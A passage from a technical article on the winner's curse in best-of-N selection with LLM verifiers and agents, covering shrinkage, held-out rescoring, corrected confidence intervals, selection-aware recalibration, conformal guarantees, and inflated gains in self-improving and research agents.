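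The formula uses the slope of the density at the winning score, where data are scarcest. Only one of the sixteen programs scored above 70, so their scores can't determine the slope there. Statisticians usually find the slope by fitting a smooth curve to many parallel results. A developer would have to combine scores from many questions, and the formula's estimate would then describe a typical candidate with that score rather than the best answer to one question.

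The statistician Bradley Efron recommended Tweedie's formula in 2011 as a remedy for selection bias. García Rasines and Young find the evidence convincing but warn that the formula protects against the bias only on average over repetitions with both new candidates and new scores. If the developer keeps rescoring the same sixteen programs, the shrunken scores of the best ones will be too low on average.

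### Scoring the winner again

*Held-out scoring* uses one set of scores to choose the winner and a separate set to report its score, as in the held-out vote share for majority voting. The noise in the second score did not affect the choice and averages zero, so that score is right on average for the winner, whatever the distribution of the true values.

The usual way to get the second score is to split the existing data. The developer could choose a program using two of each program's four calls, then report the average of the winner's other two. Each average would then have about 14 points of noise instead of 10. The choice would also be worse, since the winner's expected true lead over the average program would fall from 12.5 points to 10.2. Andrews and colleagues criticize sample splitting because it uses less data to choose and then ignores some of the data when estimating the result.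 They also develop estimators that outperform ordinary splitting.

These drawbacks matter most when the data are fixed, as in a finished clinical trial. A language-model system can usually score an answer again. The developer can use all 64 calls to choose the winner, then make four new calls to score only that answer. This adds 6% to the number of calls and does not change the choice.

The new score is right on average, but it still has 10 points of noise. Hu and Tang found a similar limit when they scored a system's starting and final instructions on 64 questions not used for selection. This removed the average bias in the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

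A developer who trusts the normal model can reduce the noise by also using the old calls. Suppose the four new calls average 60. All eight calls about the winner then average 67.5, with a noise variance of 50 and a reliability of two-thirds. Shrinking that average gives 61.7%, with a standard deviation of about 6 points instead of 10. This estimate is more precise, but it relies on the prior again.

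Held-out scores stop being right on average if someone selects on them. Suppose the system acts only when the new score is at least 70. For a program that first scored 75, the new scores that pass this threshold average 77.5, while the true pass rate in those cases averages 67.5%. Trying the runner-up whenever the winner's new score is disappointing creates the same problem.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adapts held-out scoring for developers who compare many prompts or programs on one benchmark. Its method, SIREN, freezes the shortlist when the search ends, then repeatedly splits the benchmark questions, selecting a winner on one part and evaluating it on the other. SIREN estimates the performance of the whole tune-then-deploy procedure, rather than of one particular winner, and computes confidence intervals by resampling the questions.

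### Errors that a second call repeats

New calls to the same judge repeat its stable misjudgments, and the developer can't estimate the size of these errors from the sixteen scores. The developer estimated a variance of 100 for real differences between programs by subtracting the noise between calls. Suppose half of that variance comes from the judge's stable misjudgments of particular programs. The winner's true pass rate is then about 56% on average. Shrinkage still gives 62.5%, because it treats every stable difference as real. New calls would also average 62.5%, so the two methods would agree on an estimate that is too high.

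Making more calls before the choice doesn't solve the problem either. With unlimited calls about every program, the winner's score would average about 17.7 points above the mean, but its true pass rate would be only 8.8 points above. The remaining overstatement would come entirely from the judge's stable misjudgments.

Running new tests on the winning program removes this error if the tests are a fair sample of what the program has to do. With 25 randomly chosen tests, the observed pass rate would be right on average, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. A person could check an answer that no program can test.

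### Intervals for a winner

When scoring again is impossible or expensive, statisticians can calculate a range for the winner's true value from the original scores. The usual 95% interval for the winning program is 75 ± 19.6. If all sixteen programs were equally good, intervals calculated this way would contain the winner's true value only 67% of the time.

Corrected intervals come with one of two guarantees. An *unconditional* 95% interval contains the winner's true value in 95% of repetitions, whichever candidate wins. A *conditional* one does so in 95% of the repetitions in which a particular candidate wins. Suppose one program truly passes 70% of tests and another 30%, and each score has 10 points of noise. The worse program wins about once in 430 comparisons, and only with a very lucky score. A standard unconditional interval misses its true value in nearly half of those wins, but they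 are too rare to affect the overall rate much.

Andrews and colleagues' conditional method accounts for the winning score having had to beat the runner-up's 70. If the noise is independent and normal, the winner's score follows a normal curve cut off below 70. The method estimates the true value as the one that would make 75 the median of this curve, which is about 64%. Among estimators with the same conditional guarantee, it has the smallest expected loss under a wide range of loss functions.

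For the sixteen programs, the conditional 95% interval runs from about 0% to 93%. The interval is wide because narrowly beating a score of 70 is weak evidence of how good a program is. If the runner-up had scored 50, the interval would be 54% to 95%, close to the uncorrected one. If the runner-up had scored 74, the central estimate would fall to about 7%, even though the winning score would still be 75.

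Their *hybrid* method prevents such extremes. It starts from a projection interval, which is wide enough to cover all sixteen true values at once with a chosen probability. It then applies the conditional calculation, assuming that the true value lies within that interval. If a tenth of the allowed 5% error goes to the first step, the hybrid interval is 39% to 94%. A projection interval alone, with the full 5%, would be 75 ± 29.5. Both intervals have only the unconditional guarantee.

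These calculations assume, at least approximately, normal scores and a known pattern of noise. In tests with non-normal data in *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (2022), conditional methods gave much shorter intervals but missed the true value too often, although their coverage improved with larger samples. The paper's own method makes weaker assumptions but gives wider intervals. In simulations for *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024), this method's average interval was wider than the hybrid method's in every setting.

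*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) proposes the *zoom correction*, which needs only a limit on how often each score can have a large error and lets the errors depend on one another in any way. The method begins with a Bonferroni interval, which divides the 5% error allowance equally among the candidates. It then tries to exclude candidates that are far behind, so that the rest can share almost the whole allowance and have shorter intervals. If all the other candidates are far behind, the winner's interval approaches the uncorrected one.

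The step-by-step version works as follows for the lower end of the interval:

1. Calculate the interval's radius for all the remaining candidates. For sixteen programs, it is 29.6 points.
2. Take the lowest-scoring candidate that remains. If it is within four radii of the winner, stop and use the current radius.
3. Otherwise, remove it, subtract a small amount from the error allowance, and repeat.

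In the example, the lowest program is 50 points behind, but four radii are 118 points, which is more than any possible gap on a percentage scale. The procedure therefore stops immediately without excluding any programs, and the radius remains 29.6 points. If the developer had made 64 calls per program and obtained the same averages, the noise would be 2.5 points. The zoom correction would then exclude six programs, but the radius would fall only from 7.4 points to 7.1. The correction is more useful when there are hundreds of candidates and only a few are competitive.

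The same calculation shows which candidates could truly be the best. Zrnic and Fithian prove that, with at least 95% probability, the best candidate's score is within two radii of the winner's. With four calls per program, all sixteen candidates are within that range.

Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, get shorter conditional intervals by adding a little randomness to the choice. Their system picks each candidate with probability proportional to exp(X/t), where X is the candidate's score and a lower t makes the highest score more likely to win. The user limits how far the chosen score may fall below the highest on average. If the limit is half a standard deviation of the scores, the system picks the program that scored 75 about 86% of the time and the runner-up about 11% of the time. The average drop is less than one point, well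 below the limit of about 7.

In their simulation with normal data, the standard conditional intervals were about six times as long as their own. Sample splitting gave intervals closer in length to theirs but chose noticeably worse candidates. The zoom intervals did not achieve conditional coverage, but Zrnic and Fithian do not claim that they do.

The unconditional guarantee is usually enough for answers sampled for one question, because "candidate 3" is only the third sample and won't be compared again. The conditional guarantee matters more when someone chooses among named models or prompts and then recommends one. When new calls are easy to make, though, held-out scoring is simpler than any of these methods. Four new calls give an ordinary interval of ±19.6 points that needs no correction for selection.

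### Why sample splitting can fail

All of these intervals describe the judge's long-run score, so they don't correct the judge's systematic errors. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how large such errors can become even when the choice and the evaluation use separate data.

Researchers have studied how to assign refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They train a model on past assignments, use it to choose a city for each person, and then use a model to predict how many more people would find jobs. Nobody observes how a refugee would have done in a different city, so the predicted gain depends on the model.

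Bastani and colleagues built a simulation that resembled the real problem, except that no assignment could do better than a random one. The standard method still reported a gain of about 60%. Published estimates for real refugee programmes range from 22% to 75%. The false gain persisted when they used a more elaborate method with repeated resampling.

Sample splitting would remove the bias if the models' errors were only random noise. But two models trained on separate halves of the data can share a systematic error, for example if both use a form that is too simple for the real relationship. More flexible models have a related problem, because developers restrain them from fitting noise, which pulls their predictions towards zero where data are scarce. This bias may be small on past cases but large on the unusual ones that an optimizer picks. Bastani and colleagues prove that the false gain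 can be arbitrarily large even if the model is accurate, stable and calibrated, past assignments were random, the model family includes the true relationship, and the evaluation uses separate data.

Verifiers can fail in the same way. Suppose a developer trains two verifiers on separate halves of a set of labelled answers, then uses one to pick an answer and the other to score it. If both halves lack examples of some persuasive kind of wrong answer, both verifiers may overrate such an answer, and the second score would then appear to confirm the first.

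Bastani and colleagues recommend using observed outcomes instead. If past refugees went at random to one of three equally likely cities, researchers can look only at those whose actual city matches the model's recommendation. Weighting each of these people by three gives an estimate of the outcome if everyone followed the recommendations, and this estimate doesn't depend on predictions. It can be very noisy when there are many options, since few past assignments will match. The simulation shows that model-based predictions can't establish a gain, but it doesn't show that real refugee matching fails. After hearing the criticism, one of the refugee research groups estimated its gains without a model.

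The shift towards hard questions is a separate problem that arises even when scores have no random noise. In the earlier easy/hard example, a second call would change nothing, and an interval for the verifier's long-run score would be centred on the wrong number. Using the other candidates' scores can help, as it did in that example. Another remedy is to fit the correction on labelled answers chosen by the same procedure, as both Zhuang and colleagues and *Certified by Abstention* do.

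| Correction | Random scoring noise | Systematic verifier error | Shift towards hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage or Tweedie's formula, fitted on pooled single answers | Removed on average for single answers, if the model is right | Remains | Remains |
| Shrinkage that also uses the other scores for the question | Removed on average, if the model is right | Remains | Reduced, if those scores reveal difficulty |
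| New calls to the same verifier about the winner | Bias removed, new noise added | Remains | Remains |
| New, representative tests of the winner | Bias removed, new noise added | Removed | Removed |
| Conditional, hybrid or zoom interval | Covered at the stated rate, if the assumptions hold | Remains | Remains |

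## Recalibrating on answers chosen the same way

A developer with enough questions whose correct answers are known can measure how often the returned answers are right and report that rate, without modelling the noise. If those answers were selected the same way as the ones users will receive, the measured rate reflects the combined effect of scoring noise, the verifier's systematic errors and the shift towards hard questions.

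### Fitting the map

For a best-of-16 system, the procedure has four steps:

1. Sample 16 candidates for each labelled question, using the same model, prompt and temperature as in deployment.
2. Score them with the deployed verifier and pick the one the system would return.
3. Record its score and whether it is correct.
4. Fit a map from score to the chance of being correct, and apply it to each winning score in deployment.

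Ordinary calibration differs only in the second step, where it takes an answer without choosing among samples. Selection-aware recalibration therefore needs sixteen times as much sampling but no more labels, because someone has to grade only one answer per question either way.

Zhuang and colleagues fit their map in two stages. The first is a logistic regression with four inputs:

log-odds of being correct = a + b × (winning score) + c × (mean candidate score) + d × N + e × log N

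The second stage is an isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting function that never decreases. Suppose the first stage predicts 60%, 70% and 80% for three equal groups of answers, and the groups are actually 58%, 74% and 70% correct. Accuracy falls from the second group to the third, so the isotonic fit merges them and gives both 72%. The isotonic stage corrects the confidence values without reversing the order set by the logistic stage.

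### Why the mean candidate score helps

In the easy/hard example with four candidates, a high-scoring winner is right between 48% and 95% of the time, depending on how many of the four scored high. A map that uses only the winning score assigns all these cases the average, 76%. The mean candidate score reveals the number of high scorers, so a map that also uses the mean can assign each case its own confidence.

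Including the mean also makes the map less sensitive to changes in the mix of questions. Suppose a developer fits the map when half of the questions are easy, and later only a fifth are. High-scoring winners are then right about 60% of the time. The verifier's original 85% is 25 points too high, and the map based on the winning score alone is about 17 points too high. A map that also uses the number of high scorers is only about 6 points too high on average. It still errs because the difficulty is uncertain when two of the four answers score high, and the map then relies on the old mix of questions.

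The mean is stronger evidence of how easy the question is when there are more candidates. If three-quarters of the candidates score high, the odds that the question is easy are 16 to 1 with four candidates and about 65,000 to 1 with sixteen. A regression that only adds the four inputs can't give the mean more weight as N grows, but it could if the product of the mean and N were included as a fifth input.

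### How far the gap shrinks

Zhuang and colleagues applied the same idea to systems that route questions, such as those that reason at length only when the first answer is uncertain. They grouped questions by initial confidence and fitted a separate isotonic map for each group. The table gives the range of confidence gaps in percentage points.

| System | Ordinary calibration | Fitted on returned answers |
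|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, unseen datasets | +0.8 to +14.6 | −1.2 to +0.3 |
| Reason only when uncertain | up to +16 | −1.5 to +2.1 |
| Pass uncertain questions to a larger model | +2.3 to +8.4 | −0.6 to +0.5 |
| Choose an answer, then reason | +2.1 to +7.3 | −1.4 to +0.7 |
| Another developer's routing system | −10.7 to +18.1 | −7.4 to +4.4 |

The researchers also report that, after correction, the gap was between −2.7 and +2.1 points in all 184 settings. The last row of the table does not fall within that range because it comes from public records of an outside system, which are not among the 184. None of the other rows reaches −2.7, so the table must cover only some of the settings.

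A third figure is harder to reconcile with the best-of-N row. Maps moved to unseen datasets left up to 6.1 points of overconfidence, but that row also covers unseen datasets and never exceeds +0.3. The most likely explanation is that the verifiers had not trained on the datasets in that row, but the maps had been fitted on labelled answers from them. If so, the correction leaves about one point of error when the developer has labels from the new dataset, and up to six otherwise.

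The best-of-N maps were accurate at numbers of candidates they had not been fitted on. They were fitted at N = 1, 4 and 16 and tested at values from 2 to 32. The constant, N and log N terms can together match any three averages exactly, so good results at 4 and 16 prove little. The results at 32, twice the largest fitted value, are better evidence.

These gaps are all averages, so a map could pass this test and still mislead a user who acts only on the most confident answers.

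### A verifier that reads all the candidates

A developer can train a verifier to evaluate the whole batch of candidates together instead of correcting the score afterwards. The Multi-Sequence Verifier in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) predicts whether each candidate is correct. It uses the answering model's internal activations for every candidate and the share of candidates that agree with each answer.

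On AMC12, a set of competition problems, the verifier that saw candidates together chose a correct answer from 64 candidates 58.7% of the time, compared with 55.2% for the best verifier that scored candidates separately. On AIME, its Brier score (the average squared difference between confidence and outcome) was about half that of a simple probe. A version trained to see one candidate at a time did no better than the probe, so the improvement came from seeing the other candidates and not from the larger network.

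It was better calibrated on the answers it chose than the other verifiers were on theirs. In principle, a verifier that correctly used everything in the batch would meet Zhuang and colleagues' condition for staying calibrated under selection. But a trained verifier makes errors, and picking the answer it scores highest still favours overestimates, so a developer should also check its calibration on the answers it picks. The method needs access to the model's activations, was tested only on mathematics, and gave consistent gains only with about 16 or more candidates.

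### Guarantees that allow for selection

*Conformal prediction* turns a prediction into a range that contains the true outcome at a chosen rate, such as 90%. With 99 past cases, it sorts their prediction errors and uses the 90th smallest as the margin around a new prediction. If the new case is like the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank among theirs, so the margin is wide enough at least 90% of the time. A case picked for its high score is not like the others, so the guarantee no longer applies to it.

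In *Confidence on the Focal*, Jin and Ren (2024) restore the guarantee by discarding past cases that would not have been picked. Their method swaps each past case with the selected one, reruns the selection, and keeps the past case only if it is selected in its new position. The errors of the kept cases then set the margin. Jin and Ren prove that the resulting range contains the true value at the promised rate among selected cases, whatever the distribution of the errors.

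They cite an earlier analysis of drug-discovery data in which more than 30% of promising-looking predictions were wrong under a method that was supposed to limit errors to 1%. In their own tests on 41,127 compounds screened against HIV, ordinary conformal prediction was overconfident about the compounds with the lowest predicted activity and too cautious about those with the highest. With a different measure of error, the pattern reversed. Their method met its target error rate in both cases.

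To apply this method to best-of-N, each case must be a whole question with all its candidates, so that past winners are compared with the new winner. For a rule that keeps the top score, the method retains past cases that score above the best loser. If each sampled answer is a separate case, the proof doesn't apply, because the losing answers come from the same question as the winner and reveal how hard that question is.

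Error limits become reliable again when developers set confidence thresholds using answers chosen the same way as those the system will return. Zhuang and colleagues certified thresholds on best-of-16 winners, and the error rate among accepted answers stayed within the 5% target for all 67 pairs of answer-writing model and verifier. With thresholds certified on single answers, the error rate had exceeded the target for 44 of those pairs. With 32 candidates on unseen datasets, error rates fell from 7.6–10.1% to 3.5–4.3%.

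Accepted answers can meet an overall error limit even when one group of them has an error rate far above it. If 10% of accepted answers come from a route with 28% errors and the rest have 2.4% errors, the overall error rate is just under 5%. Zhuang and colleagues found error rates of about 28% on the reasoning route when they applied ordinary thresholds to their smallest AutoThink model on difficult decisions in Chinese. When they certified that route separately, the system accepted none of the route's answers.

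Other methods change what the guarantee covers. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) first builds a shortlist that contains, with a chosen probability, the response people would prefer, then certifies a threshold for the judge's pick from that shortlist. The combined guarantee needs an extra assumption about how the two stages interact. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) sets thresholds to control the error rate of accepted answers, but its guarantee is asymptotic, so it holds only approximately when the calibration set is small.

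### The cost in accepted answers

*Certified by Abstention* also tested thresholds set on winning answers, using 74 calibration problems for one model and 122 for the other. The table gives the average share of answers the system accepted.

| Model and signal | One candidate | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, token probabilities | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, token probabilities | 5.4% | 0.5% |
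| Qwen3-4B, probe | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, probe | 8.7% | 22.2% |

In three of the four cases, the corrected system accepted almost nothing. But it accepted under 10% of answers even with one candidate, so selection is only part of the reason. The other part is the shortage of labels. If the true error rate is α, the chance that m accepted answers are all correct is (1 − α)^m. To certify α, that chance has to fall below the allowed failure rate δ, divided by the number of thresholds tested, G. The smallest usable set is therefore

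m = ln(G/δ) / −ln(1 − α), rounded up

With 20 thresholds and a 10% failure allowance, a 5% error limit requires 104 accepted answers with no errors, but only 74 problems were available for one of the models.

In the fourth case, choosing among 32 candidates cut the model's error rate to 12%, below the 16% target, so more answers could pass. In the other three, selection left accuracy roughly unchanged or lowered it, and the threshold had to separate reliable answers from unreliable ones among winners that all had high scores.

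Using the mean candidate score might recover some of the lost answers. With sixteen candidates in the easy/hard example, nearly every winner scores high and 30% of those winners are wrong, so no threshold on the winning score can meet a 10% error limit. A system that accepts a winner only when more than half of its batch scores high would answer about half of the questions, and 5% of those answers would be wrong. *Certified by Abstention* set its thresholds on the winning score alone, so its results don't show how many answers would be lost with a score that also used the other candidates.

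More labels also help, but how much depends on the verifier. The same paper simulated single answers with a 16% error rate and a 12% target. When the verifier scored a correct answer above a wrong one 76% of the time, an improved procedure issued a certificate in most runs with about 200 labelled problems and accepted half of the answers with about 500. At 66%, 3,000 problems weren't enough to accept half. A developer should measure this rate on winners, since selection removes the low-scoring answers that are easiest to reject.

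### When to fit the map again

A map describes one combination of generator, verifier, selection rule and mix of questions. Changing N alters how far the winners shift towards hard questions, though a map that takes N as an input can cover a range of values. A new generator changes both how often candidates are correct and how convincing the wrong ones are. A new verifier may score the same answers differently, even on the same scale from 0 to 1. Changing the sampling temperature can also matter because it changes how much the candidates vary.

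A new task is the most dangerous change because nothing in the system signals it. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, fitted a confidence map for Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA and used it unchanged on NQ-Open, another set of short factual questions. The system released an answer only if its confidence exceeded 65%, so at most 35% of released answers should have been wrong. In fact, 23% were wrong on TriviaQA and 63% on NQ-Open. Strict matching against the answer key exaggerates both figures. A partial review found 40 correct responses that had been marked wrong, split almost equally between the datasets. A scorer trained to judge answers did better, but its error rate on NQ-Open was still 46%.

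*Certified by Abstention* found the same problem with thresholds moved from GSM8K to other reasoning benchmarks. The error rate among accepted answers exceeded the target in 40 of 45 combinations where the new task's usual error rate was above the target, and in none of the 27 where it was below. In the median case, accepted answers were wrong 94% as often as all answers, so the threshold barely reduced the error rate. Both studies used single answers. A best-of-N system would face this problem in addition to any change in the effect of selection.

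Developers can detect a large change by grading a random sample of returned answers after deployment. With 100 answers and 80% accuracy, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 4 points, which is small enough to reveal a failure like the one on NQ-Open but not a gap of 6 points. Halving the standard error takes 400 answers. If developers find a gap, they can use the same labels to fit a new map.

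## Agents that act on their highest-scoring plan

An agent is a language model that takes actions, such as editing files, running experiments or moving a robot arm. Some agents write several plans, score each one and carry out the highest-scoring one. Selection can inflate that plan's score, just as it inflates a verifier's confidence in an answer, but an inflated score doesn't always lead to a worse action.

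### When inflation changes what the agent does

If an agent has to carry out one of its plans, and all the scores are equally noisy, shrinkage doesn't change which plan it picks. The agent couldn't have chosen better with those scores, but anyone who budgets around the raw forecast will tend to be disappointed.

The forecast matters more when the agent can also do nothing. Suppose success gains 1 and failure costs 4. A plan that succeeds with probability p is then worth, on average,

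p × 1 − (1 − p) × 4 = 5p − 4

The plan's expected gain is positive only if its chance of success is above 80%. If the agent estimates that chance at 85% but the true chance is 70%, it expects to gain 0.25 but loses 0.5 on average.

An inflated forecast changes this decision only when the threshold lies between the forecast and the true probability. The same 15-point error would do no harm if the forecast were 98% and the true probability 83%, because acting would still be right, or if they were 75% and 60%, because the agent would decline either way.

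A verifier whose scores are too low when tested on single answers can still cause such losses. Among answers that Zhuang and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter verifier scored at 80–90%, 92% of single answers were right, but only 78% of those selected as the highest-scoring of 32 were. With the payoffs above, an agent would gain an average of 0.6 per single answer it acted on, but lose an average of 0.1 per selected answer.

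An agent that can ask a person for review should need a higher chance of success before it acts alone. Suppose a review lowers the payoff by 0.2 and always stops a plan that would fail. The expected payoff with review is p − 0.2, which is higher than the payoff from acting directly whenever p is below 95%. An agent that forecasts a 97% chance of success will skip the review. If the true chance is 88%, it gains 0.40 on average by acting directly, when it would have gained 0.68 with a review.

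Inflated scores also distort the decision to keep searching. In the earlier example of programs with noisy test scores, the best of sixteen appeared to be 25 points above average, and the best of 100 would appear to be 35 points above. Half of that extra 10 points is noise. If writing and testing another 84 programs is worthwhile only for a gain of at least 7 points in pass rate, an agent that trusts the raw scores will continue, expecting to gain 10 points when the real gain is about 5. An agent that stops at the first plan to reach a target score can stop too early, because that score may be lucky.

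### A speculative plan against a well-tested one

When some scores are noisier than others, shrinking them toward the average can change which plan ranks first. Suppose an agent's plans for a type of task succeed 70% of the time on average, and their true chances of success vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. A speculative plan's score has 20 points of noise, and a well-tested plan's score has 5. Under the normal model, shrinkage keeps a fifth of the speculative plan's lead over the average and four-fifths of the well-tested plan's lead.

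| Plan | Raw score | Value at the raw score | Corrected estimate | Value at the corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative | 95% | +0.75 | 75% | −0.25 |
| Well tested | 85% | +0.25 | 82% | +0.10 |

The speculative plan has a much higher raw score than the well-tested plan. After correction, the speculative plan is worse than doing nothing, while the well-tested plan gives a small gain.

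The correction moves a noisier score a larger share of the way to 70%, so it doesn't penalize uncertainty when plans score below 70%, but raises their estimates. It also assumes that speculative plans are as good on average as familiar ones. If they usually do worse, the estimate for the speculative plan should be lower still, so a developer needs separate track records for the two kinds.

### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

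An agent that edits itself must repeatedly choose between changing and staying as it is. Hu and Tang built simple loops of this kind. In each round, a Qwen model read its current instructions and four questions it had answered wrongly, then wrote four new versions of the instructions. The loop scored the new versions on a fixed set of selection questions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. The tasks were solving math word problems (GSM8K), sorting questions by answer type (TREC) and sorting bank customers' messages by purpose (Banking77). Hu and Tang measured real accuracy on a separate set of 600 questions per task.

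Most changes after the first round were harmful. Only 4% to 39% of the new versions improved on the current one, depending on the model and task, so the loop had many chances to accept a bad change that scored well by luck.

For the main experiment, Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses before starting and ran each of four combinations of model and task eight times. The loop's final score exceeded real accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. On Banking77, the scores of loops with 16 questions rose by 12.5 points while real accuracy barely changed.

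Using more questions sometimes improved the agent as well as the forecast. On TREC, increasing the number of questions from 16 to 256 raised the real gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the 7-billion-parameter model. On GSM8K, the number of questions made no clear difference, but no method gained more than 3.1 points.

The forecasts were worst relative to the real gains when little room for improvement remained. The next table covers loops in which a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, started from instructions that were already good. It also covers GEPA, a published method that examines a program's failures and rewrites its instructions, starting from its own best earlier program. All figures are average gains in percentage points.

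| System and task | Reported gain, 16 questions | Real gain | Reported gain, 256 questions | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, TREC | 12.5 | −2.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Loop, Banking77 | 14.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| GEPA, TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

GEPA's real gains were no smaller with 16 questions than with 256, although its reported gains were far more inflated with 16. Smaller tests let it try more programs. In a related comparison with equal budgets, GEPA collected 91 programs with 16 questions and 9 with 256. More search can therefore make up for noisier choices, so a choice can be reasonable even when the forecast of its performance is very bad.

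### Why stricter rules did not help

If most changes are harmful, a small measured gain is weak evidence of a real one. Hu and Tang derive how large the measured gain has to be before accepting a change is worthwhile on average. Let μ be the average true effect of a proposed change, s the standard deviation of those effects, and e the standard deviation of the noise. If the errors of different candidates are independent, the loop should accept the best candidate only if

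measured gain > −μ × e² / s²

For the smaller model on Banking77 after the first round, a pilot run estimated μ at −4.6 points and s at 5.1 points. Noise levels of about 8 points with 16 questions and 2 points with 256 are near the middle of the range in their data. At those levels, the required gain is about 11 points with 16 questions and less than 1 point with 256. One more correct answer out of 16 raises the score by 6.25 points, which is enough for the simple keep-if-better rule but not for this one.

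Stricter rules of this kind improved single decisions on fresh questions but did not improve whole runs. With 16 questions, a rule based on the reasoning behind the formula ended 2.1 points below the simple rule, averaged over 32 pairs of runs. Another rule, which chose a candidate on half of the questions and accepted it only if it also won on the other half, ended 1.6 points below. Either shortfall could be due to chance. A standard significance test lost much more on TREC, 7.4 points of the gain for the smaller model and 12.3 for the larger one.

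One possible reason is that the simple rule becomes stricter by itself. Suppose the current instructions are really 60% accurate but scored 75% on the selection questions through luck. A new version has to beat 75% on the same questions, so the earlier luck makes the current instructions harder to replace. Hu and Tang call this lock-in.

The data are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. With 16 questions, the measured gains from changes accepted in the first round were too high by 9.1 points on average, very close to the 9.0 predicted by the model for fresh questions. For changes that replaced an already selected version, the measured gains were too high by 5.2 points, while the same model predicts 9.7. Lock-in can also block real improvements, so it isn't a reason to prefer small test sets.

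Correcting the forecast was much easier than finding a better acceptance rule. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused questions took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the loop used. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still too large to show whether a change of a few points is real.

Hu and Tang did not test agents that use tools, but *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) did. It covers eight runs each of GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite, two methods for improving such agents, on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. During the runs, each version of an agent got one attempt at each task, and the recorded scores rose. When the researchers gave every version eight attempts, they found that the agents had not improved and that the methods' choices between versions were about as good as chance.

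The problem also appeared when research agents developed a player for the game Hearthstone Battlegrounds. According to *Build, Don't Play* (2026), the best of many saved versions seemed to have gained 1.2 to 2.1 points on the simulated games used to choose it, but was 0.7 points worse on new games. The project then added a check for this.

Testing on new simulated games can't reveal errors in the simulator itself. Another version of the player finished first in 24.2% of simulated test games, compared with 12.8% for its predecessor, but its rating fell from 8,968 to 7,658 within 32 live games. Software failures affected 18 of those games, so a misleading simulation explains only part of the fall.

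Some developers build the check into the agent. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a system that first measures how much results vary between random seeds, the numbers that set the randomness in each run. It then repeats its best experiment with new seeds and reports the average instead of the best result. The system counts a gain as an improvement only if it is large compared with that variation and the solution works on every seed.

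### Research agents that submit their best experiment

Researchers often evaluate machine-learning research agents on MLE-bench, a collection of past Kaggle competitions. The agent writes many programs, scores them on validation data, and submits the one with the best score. A hidden test set then determines how that program would have ranked against the human competitors.

The usual measure of how well the agent chose is the *selection gap*, the test score of its best program minus the test score of the program it submitted. The gap measures the quality lost in the choice, while inflation measures how far the winning validation score exceeds the program's true performance. The gap also has its own winner's curse. The "best" program is the one with the highest test score, which may be partly due to luck, so even a very good selection rule would show some gap.

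Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, cite an earlier study in which choosing programs by test score would have raised the share of runs winning a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. They suspected that much of this gap came from inconsistent testing. Agents designed their own validation tests and reported their own scores, so a program could score highest because of an easy split of the data, or even get a perfect score because of a mistake in the testing code.

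In AIRA2, the agent trains on 80% of the labelled data, and a separate program scores every submission on a hidden 10%. The remaining 10% plays no part in the search and is used to choose the final submission. With this setup, the average submission beat 71.8% of human entries after 24 hours and 76.0% after 72 hours. When the agent tested itself, the figures were 56.8% and 56.3%, so two more days of search brought no improvement. Fixed, hidden tests reduced the selection gap to about 4 percentile points at 24 hours and slightly less at 72.

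Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation, not memorization of the validation data, caused the earlier decline. They found that making the final choice on data already used in the search worked almost as well as making it on untouched data. This doesn't rule out selection as a cause, because a search that keeps a mediocre program because it was scored on an easy split suffers from a winner's curse even if the program has memorized nothing.

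*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compares five ways of organizing the search, all with GLM 5.2 and 24 hours per task. The table gives the average percentage of human entries beaten on 29 tasks.

| Search method | Best program by test score | Program the agent chose | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One continuous session | 71.2 | 69.3 | 1.9 |
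| Always refine the latest program | 66.9 | 64.7 | 2.2 |
| Always refine the program with the best validation score | 69.0 | 66.2 | 2.8 |
| Balance refinement with exploration | 70.9 | 66.9 | 4.0 |
| Best-of-N over independent attempts | 71.0 | 64.2 | 6.8 |

Independent attempts found programs as good as those from the continuous session, but most of that benefit was lost in the final choice. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that this happened because the attempts' scores weren't comparable. A single session usually tests all its programs on one data split, while each independent attempt designs its own. An unusually easy split therefore inflates every score in a session, but in best-of-N it inflates only the scores of the attempt that used it, which favours that attempt over the others.

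They offer this as a hypothesis, and their tests of remedies give it mixed support. Starting every attempt from a shared baseline program with a common validation method cut the gap from 5.4 to 2.0 points in 12-hour runs. But the best program got worse, and the chosen one beat 61.2% of human entries, down from 62.6%. Stricter written guidelines for validation cut the gap to 3.8 points and raised the chosen program's result to 63.7%. The differences between the chosen programs are too small to establish which remedy is best.

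Another experiment gives some evidence against the idea that agents choose better when they share information. On 14 tasks, three parallel sessions had a gap of 4.0 points when they worked separately and 9.7 points when they could message one another. The idea could still be right, because sharing messages isn't the same as sharing a validation split.

### Why some research agents overfit very little

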